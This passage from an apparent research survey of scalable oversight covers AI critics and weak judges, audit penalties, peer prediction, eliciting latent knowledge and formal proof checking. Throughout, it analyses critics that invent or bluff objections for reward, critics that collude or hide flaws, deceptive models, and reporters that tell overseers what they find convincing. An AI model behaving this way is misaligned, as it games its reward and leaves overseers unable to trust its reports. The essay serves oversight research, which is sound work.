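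In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge nearly always checked. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony. Across versions of the experiment with and without rebuttals, the gpt-oss judge checked 67 to 82% of the time without a critic and 16 to 31% with one. Since the weak critics and the judges who often didn't check were in the same pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects.

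A judge may appear to check an objection without actually doing so. In one problem, the solver's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input, though it misstated what the program printed. The gpt-oss judge then wrote out a table of test results that relied on a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the program, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

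Even the judges that gained may have relied heavily on testimony. In a follow-up to the paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The 98% checking rate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only verdicts that were correct. On the other hand, the questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, so the judge might have done worse on them anyway. Critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

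The size of the gain depended on the baseline. For the larger Qwen pair, giving the judge a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with a model as large as the critic cut it to 3.3. In both cases the judge had become better at working without a critic. The follow-up added mathematics problems and found gains in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 75 with a critic and 68 when the solver argued alone. But it also scored 75 when it read only the solution, so the critic had only offset the harm done by the solver's one-sided defence.

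Eight pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In earlier work with a different form of debate, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both sides were wrong.

The critics in the five original pairings seldom attacked correct solutions, doing so in 0.8 to 1.7% of all logic debates and 3.0 to 10.7% of all coding debates. The researchers think false objections are harder to make plausible in the logic puzzles, where the judge can compare a claimed rule with several examples, than in code the judge doesn't run.

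The rates look less reassuring as a share of the objections raised. Depending on the critic, 3% to 33% of objections were to correct solutions. A critic can also invent a flaw in a wrong solution, so the share of fabricated objections may be higher.

These critics had not learned from the judge's verdicts. On the coding problems, their instructions also said that a critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about critics trained to get answers rejected. The researchers recommend testing a critic on problems with known answers before relying on it, to measure whether it classifies solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it reports. No such problems exist for flaws that nobody can confirm, and a good result on easier problems is again the weaker kind of track record.

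## Ways to reward true objections without checking each one

An evaluator who can't settle an objection may know a specialist who can. If the specialist needs a month for each objection, a developer can't send them all, but could send one in twenty and attach a large penalty to any that prove false. Other proposals use a little reliable checking to cover more objections, or replace it with other evidence, such as agreement between critics or signals from inside the model.

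### Random audits

Suppose the evaluator accepts an uncheckable objection with probability a, which earns the critic one point, and specialists audit a random share p of all objections. An audited objection earns one point if it is genuine and loses F points if it is fabricated. An invented objection then earns on average

(1 − p)a − pF

which is negative once F is greater than a(1 − p)/p. The table gives this threshold for an acceptance probability of 0.6.

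| Share of objections audited | Penalty above which inventing stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4 |
| 5% | 11.4 |
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 2.4 |

When nobody can check objections, a penalty for rejected ones falls on true and invented objections alike. An audit penalty, F, applies only to objections that an audit finds to be invented. If a genuine objection earns 0.6 on average without an audit and 1 with one, then at an audit rate of 5% it earns 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62, however large F is.

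A very large penalty still deters honest critics that are unsure of their objections. At F = 12, an objection is worth raising if it has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. At F = 60, the chance has to exceed 80%, so a critic that is 70% sure of a fatal gap does best to say nothing.

The formula also assumes that training follows the average reward. Group relative policy optimisation, in its usual form, divides the reward differences in each group by their standard deviation, which limits the effect of a single penalty. Suppose each group contains eight critiques of a sound proof, of which four raise no objection and four invent one. If specialists audit 5% of objections, 81% of groups contain no audited objection, and training on these groups pushes the critic toward inventing objections. Training on the other groups pushes it away from inventing them, but a penalty of 1,000 has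 hardly more effect than one of 100. In this example, no penalty is enough to discourage invention overall until specialists audit about a fifth of the objections.

A developer can avoid huge penalties by leaving the evaluator's opinion out of the critic's reward. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses such a scheme for students who grade each other's essays. Teaching staff mark a random sample of the essays and reward the students who graded them for matching the staff's marks. Every other grade earns a fixed amount. Suppose a student needs at least 0.1 extra points to make careful reading worth the effort, and careful reading raises the expected reward for a checked grade by 0.5 points. The student then does better by grading carefully if staff check more than 0.1/0.5, or 20%, of the grades, whatever the other students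 do. Gao and colleagues report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class.

One way is to give a critic the same reward for an unaudited objection as for staying silent. Any penalty for objections that an audit finds false then makes the expected reward for inventing a flaw lower than the reward for silence. The drawback is that if only 5% of objections are audited, the critic learns nothing from the other 95%.

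Both schemes need someone who can give a trustworthy verdict. Gao and colleagues describe such a verdict as costly but almost always possible to get. For an objection that no specialist can settle, p is 0. If the evaluator's acceptance still earns a point, an invented objection of this kind still earns 0.6 points on average, however large the finite penalty.

Audits can deter even these inventions if the critic can't tell which objections specialists might audit. Suppose specialists can settle a quarter of all objections and audit a fifth of those, or 5% of the total. A penalty above 11.4 is then enough to deter a critic that can't tell which objections specialists can settle. A critic that can tell is able to invent only objections they can't settle and earn 0.6 for each. Training rewards the critic for learning the difference, and it may need only the length of a proof or the obscurity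 of its subject to do so.

### Paying only for confirmed flaws

Instead of sampling, a developer can reward the critic only when a reliable check confirms its objection. In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a policy write short biographies and a critic pick out one statement that was probably wrong. An automated checker compared that statement with Wikipedia. If it was wrong, the critic received a reward of 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the rewards were reversed, so the critic gained nothing by objecting to a true statement.

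In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89% with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 87% with 439,000 checks. For code, the critic proposed test cases that a program might fail, and an instruction-tuned Qwen coding model's average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran about 40 times as many tests reached 55.9.

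These gains depended on the checker. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model with random verdicts in place of the checker's, 60.7% of its facts were correct, slightly below the 61.9% before training. Training the critic also mattered. With a frozen critic, the smaller model's biographies became about as accurate as with a trained one, but partly because they included less information. They contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

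The scheme fails when the checker can't confirm a real flaw, because the critic earns the same for reporting it as for making one up. Suppose a proof contains a wrong sign, which a program can detect, and a fatal gap, which only a specialist could see. The critic earns a point for the sign and nothing for the gap, so it learns to look for sign errors. The policy loses nothing for the gap either. It gets the same rewards as it would from an evaluator who ignored every uncheckable objection, so it learns to correct only what the checker can catch.

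A developer could leave unresolved objections out of the training data and pass them to people, instead of counting them as failures. Training would no longer teach the critic to suppress these objections, but it would still give it no reason to look for deep flaws.

### Critiques of critiques

If an objection is too hard to judge, a critique of the objection might be easier to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, argue that a critique of a long proof focuses on the steps that matter, so a reader has less to assess. They expect each further level of critique to reduce the work in the same way.

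They tested this with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of exam. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two people's answers, criticised them and gave their own answer (a first-level critique). Still others also saw two of those critiques, criticised them and gave their own answer (a critique of critiques). The last column of the table shows a majority vote among several first-level critiques, which together took about as much work as one critique of critiques.

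| Exam | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

People became more accurate at each level, usually without taking longer. But a critique of critiques beat the vote by only 0 to 4 percentage points, and each of the 64 questions was worth 1.6 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reading other people's reasoning helps, and weak evidence that a second level of criticism is better than more criticism at the first level.

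People also judged the work of AI models on questions that most of them found too hard. On their own, they answered 44% of the mathematics questions correctly. After reading two answers and two critiques by a large Qwen model, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the model's critiques. On an English test, people at the same level were right 64% of the time, compared with 66% for the critiques. Wen and colleagues had left out questions that the model always got wrong, which are the ones where an evaluator most needs help.

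AI models gained little from criticising their own criticism, and they rarely recovered when everything they read was wrong. Google's Gemma2 9B gave the right answer 13.6% of the time when it criticised two wrong answers, 4.8% when it reviewed two wrong critiques, and 2.7% one level higher.

The questions also had short answers that the participants could try to work out themselves. When nobody can check an objection, another level of criticism helps only if it produces a claim that somebody can check. A second critic might say that the first quoted a line that isn't in the proof, and the evaluator could check that by searching the proof. But if the second critic replies that the first misunderstood the theory, the evaluator has two claims they can't check. Rebuttals in debate have the same limit, and so does the meta-verifier that DeepSeek used to review its critic.

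### Paying critics for predicting each other

A chain of reviewers also leaves open how to reward the last one. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (an early version of a 2005 article), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) object that rating the raters only moves the problem of motivating honest reports up a level. Their alternative, *peer prediction*, compares each report with another report on the same thing and doesn't require a known answer.

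Their numerical example also applies to critics. Suppose half of all proofs are sound, and a critic finds no problem in 85% of sound proofs and 45% of flawed ones. When one critic finds a problem, there is still a 54% chance that a second critic will find none. If the developer rewarded critics for agreeing, the first critic would therefore do better on average by reporting no problem.

Peer prediction treats each critic's report as a forecast of the other critic's report. Reporting a problem counts as a forecast that the other critic has a 54% chance of finding none, and reporting no problem counts as a forecast that this chance is 71%. The critic's reward is the logarithm of the probability its forecast gave to what the other critic reported. After finding a problem, a critic's expected reward is −0.69 if it reports the problem and −0.75 if it hides it. Honesty is the better choice as long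 as the other critic is honest.

If every critic reports "no problem" regardless of what it found, each scores log 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 for honest critics. No critic can raise its score by being the only one to report a problem, so the habit persists. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each critic's partner at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the reports look suspicious. The random choice hinders deliberate collusion, but critics with similar training can settle on the same habit without communicating.

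Later versions of the method lower the reward for answers that are common across many tasks, so participants no longer benefit from always giving the same report. Gao and colleagues prove that this doesn't solve the problem if participants share easy-to-get information that has nothing to do with quality. For example, students can all see how long an essay is without reading it, and if they all grade by length, their grades predict each other perfectly. No general scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honest work earns the highest reward in every such case.

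AI critics could likewise coordinate by basing their objections on a hurried style or an unfamiliar method. Random audits would stop this, but in every version of peer prediction that Gao and colleagues examined, making honesty the most rewarding outcome took at least as many audits as it would without peer prediction.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea to language models. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to written reviews by having a language model estimate how likely one review is, given another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) built on that work to score model-written reviews.

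Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as a training reward. A small model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer it read earns

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

so an answer that doubles the expert's probability for the other one earns log 2, or about 0.69. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

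Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the loss, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, judges did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked with an expert over 100 times smaller than the participants.

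The scores' correlation with accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four copies of a model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two of the copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers did better more consistently, though the results were mixed when three copies were deceptive.

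Shared mistakes are harder to handle than deception because nobody has to lie. The theory counts a participant as honest if it reports what it believes, so critics that all misread the same step earn their rewards by predicting each other's misreading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests this could be common among strong models. It tested three leading models from different companies as judges on a benchmark where each was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Weaker open models were less accurate but shared fewer errors.

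Peer prediction can also punish a critic for being the only one to find a real flaw. Suppose a critic has found a gap and knows that 90% of other critics will report no problem. Under the scoring rule in the example, it expects a score of about −0.63 for reporting the gap and −0.43 for hiding it. Miller and colleagues describe the same weakness in people who can guess what the next rater will think, and compare them to employees who tell the boss what the boss already believes. Most critics miss deep flaws, so the weakness matters most for those, which are also the hardest for the evaluator to check.

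### Training on flaws people can check

A developer could also train the critic only on flaws that people can check, where the rewards are reliable, and rely on its honesty carrying over to flaws they can't check. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, later co-led OpenAI's work on aligning systems far more capable than people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, he argued that training on human feedback won't scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

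*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* sets out Leike's case for relying partly on generalisation. A strong model may already represent the difference between true and false statements. Training it on questions people can answer, even with some mistakes, might then teach it to tell the truth on questions they can't. Leike proposed that people judge what they can with an AI critic's help, and that a model trained on those judgments extend them to cases people can't judge.

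Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this can fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and can predict what the cameras will show. A second part of the system, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. People train the reporter on simple situations where they can work out whether the diamond is still there.

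One reporter that fits this training, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, puts what the system has worked out into words. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the simple situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. If a thief later swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

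A critic trained on checkable flaws might learn to object when a step is false, or when a person would conclude that the step is false. The two rules agree on every objection that people judge correctly, but they differ on objections that people can't check, where the second rule produces whatever people find convincing. If the people checking sometimes make mistakes, the second rule fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

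Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method would fail, so they argue that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. They think it plausible that the most natural way for the system to answer is to translate what it already knows. But checking the critic on easy flaws can't show which kind it is, because a translator and a human simulator would both pass.

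Some proposals try to make the two kinds of reporter give different answers during training. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, describes rewarding a reporter for being sensitive to what is really happening. For example, a hacked camera can show the same picture after the diamond is stolen as a working camera shows when it is safe. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while an honest reporter can tell them apart. The equivalent for critics would be two proofs that look equally sound to the evaluator, one with a flaw its author inserted. As with inserted bugs, this works only for flaws that somebody knows how to create.

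Leike also called the method a "leap of faith on generalization", and expected superhuman models to recognise when people were taking that leap. Leike preferred to add many consistency tests as a safeguard. For instance, a developer could ask the critic about the same step in separate conversations, or compare its objection with its assessments of similar steps elsewhere. A critic that passed all the tests would be either honest or extraordinarily good at lying consistently.

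Such tests can separate genuine objections from invented ones without settling whether any particular objection is true. Suppose a genuine objection passes each test 95% of the time and an invented one 70% of the time. If the tests are independent, 77% of genuine objections and 17% of invented ones pass all five. If half of all objections are genuine, about 82% of those that pass all five are genuine. The tests would be less informative if a critic that fooled one could usually fool the others, or if the critic's reward depended on passing them. A critic that sincerely misreads a step might pass every test, because it would misread the step the same way in each conversation.

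### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal computation as well as its output. If a critic has worked out that a step is sound but objects anyway, its internal activity might reveal this even when the objection looks convincing. Leike counted agreement with such evidence as one of the tests of consistency.

The Gemini experiment of 2026 offers some indirect support for the premise. Its critic learned to classify solutions more easily than it learned to lead the judge to the right verdict, so a critic can have information that its arguments don't convey to the evaluator. But this evidence comes from the critic's verdicts after training on labels. It doesn't show that researchers can read such information from the internals of a critic that is hiding it, or that they can do so for flaws that no one can label.

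Reading a model's own judgment of a step from its internals would require knowing which internal pattern means "this step is false". We could look for a pattern that matches cases with known answers, but if the people who labelled those cases were right, a pattern that means "a person would think this step is false" matches them too. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

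A detector that works on an ordinary model might also stop working on a critic that is rewarded for objections that pass it. Qiu and colleagues point out that research on detecting deception has tended to study models as they are, without considering how rewards shape them.

Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what the critic believes, so it would clear every false objection made in good faith. It would still help against a critic that had learned to bluff, like the one trained with the weakened Gemini judge, if those bluffs were deliberate.

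### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle some objections that no person has time to follow. If the policy writes its proof in Lean, the checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A critic that alleges a gap in an accepted proof is wrong, and the evaluator can establish this without understanding the theorem. Readers could rule out gaps in the steps of the 17-million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 in this way.

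A checker can also confirm objections to a proof written in ordinary prose. If the critic thinks a lemma is false, it can state the lemma in Lean and prove its negation. The checker could then serve the same purpose as Wikipedia in the biography experiment, and a fabricated claim that the lemma is false would earn no reward.

More often, a critic of a proof claims that a step lacks justification, which is harder to confirm. A checker can confirm that a given argument fills the gap, but not that no argument could. If a search for a formal proof of the step fails, the step may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove.

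A developer could avoid this problem by requiring the policy to formally prove any step that the critic challenges. The policy would lose its reward if it failed, and the critic would receive a penalty if the policy succeeded. This would discourage the critic from challenging steps that the policy could probably prove. The rule would reject some sound proofs because the policy couldn't formalise a difficult step, which would push the policy toward arguments that are easy to formalise.

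None of this settles whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a statement that looks right may differ in meaning from the textbook theorem. A critic that reports such a mismatch may be right even though the checker accepts the proof. Judging the report requires someone who understands both versions, as Commelin said of Lean proofs in general. An expert can compare the two versions of a short, famous statement quite easily, but a new theory may rest on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

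The same limit applies to programs. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it can't settle an objection that the specification leaves out something the user needs. Outside mathematics and software, there is often no formal statement to check. For example, if a critic objects that a climate plan relies on a mistaken economic forecast, the dispute is about how people and markets will behave, and a checker could confirm only that the plan's conclusions follow from its assumptions.
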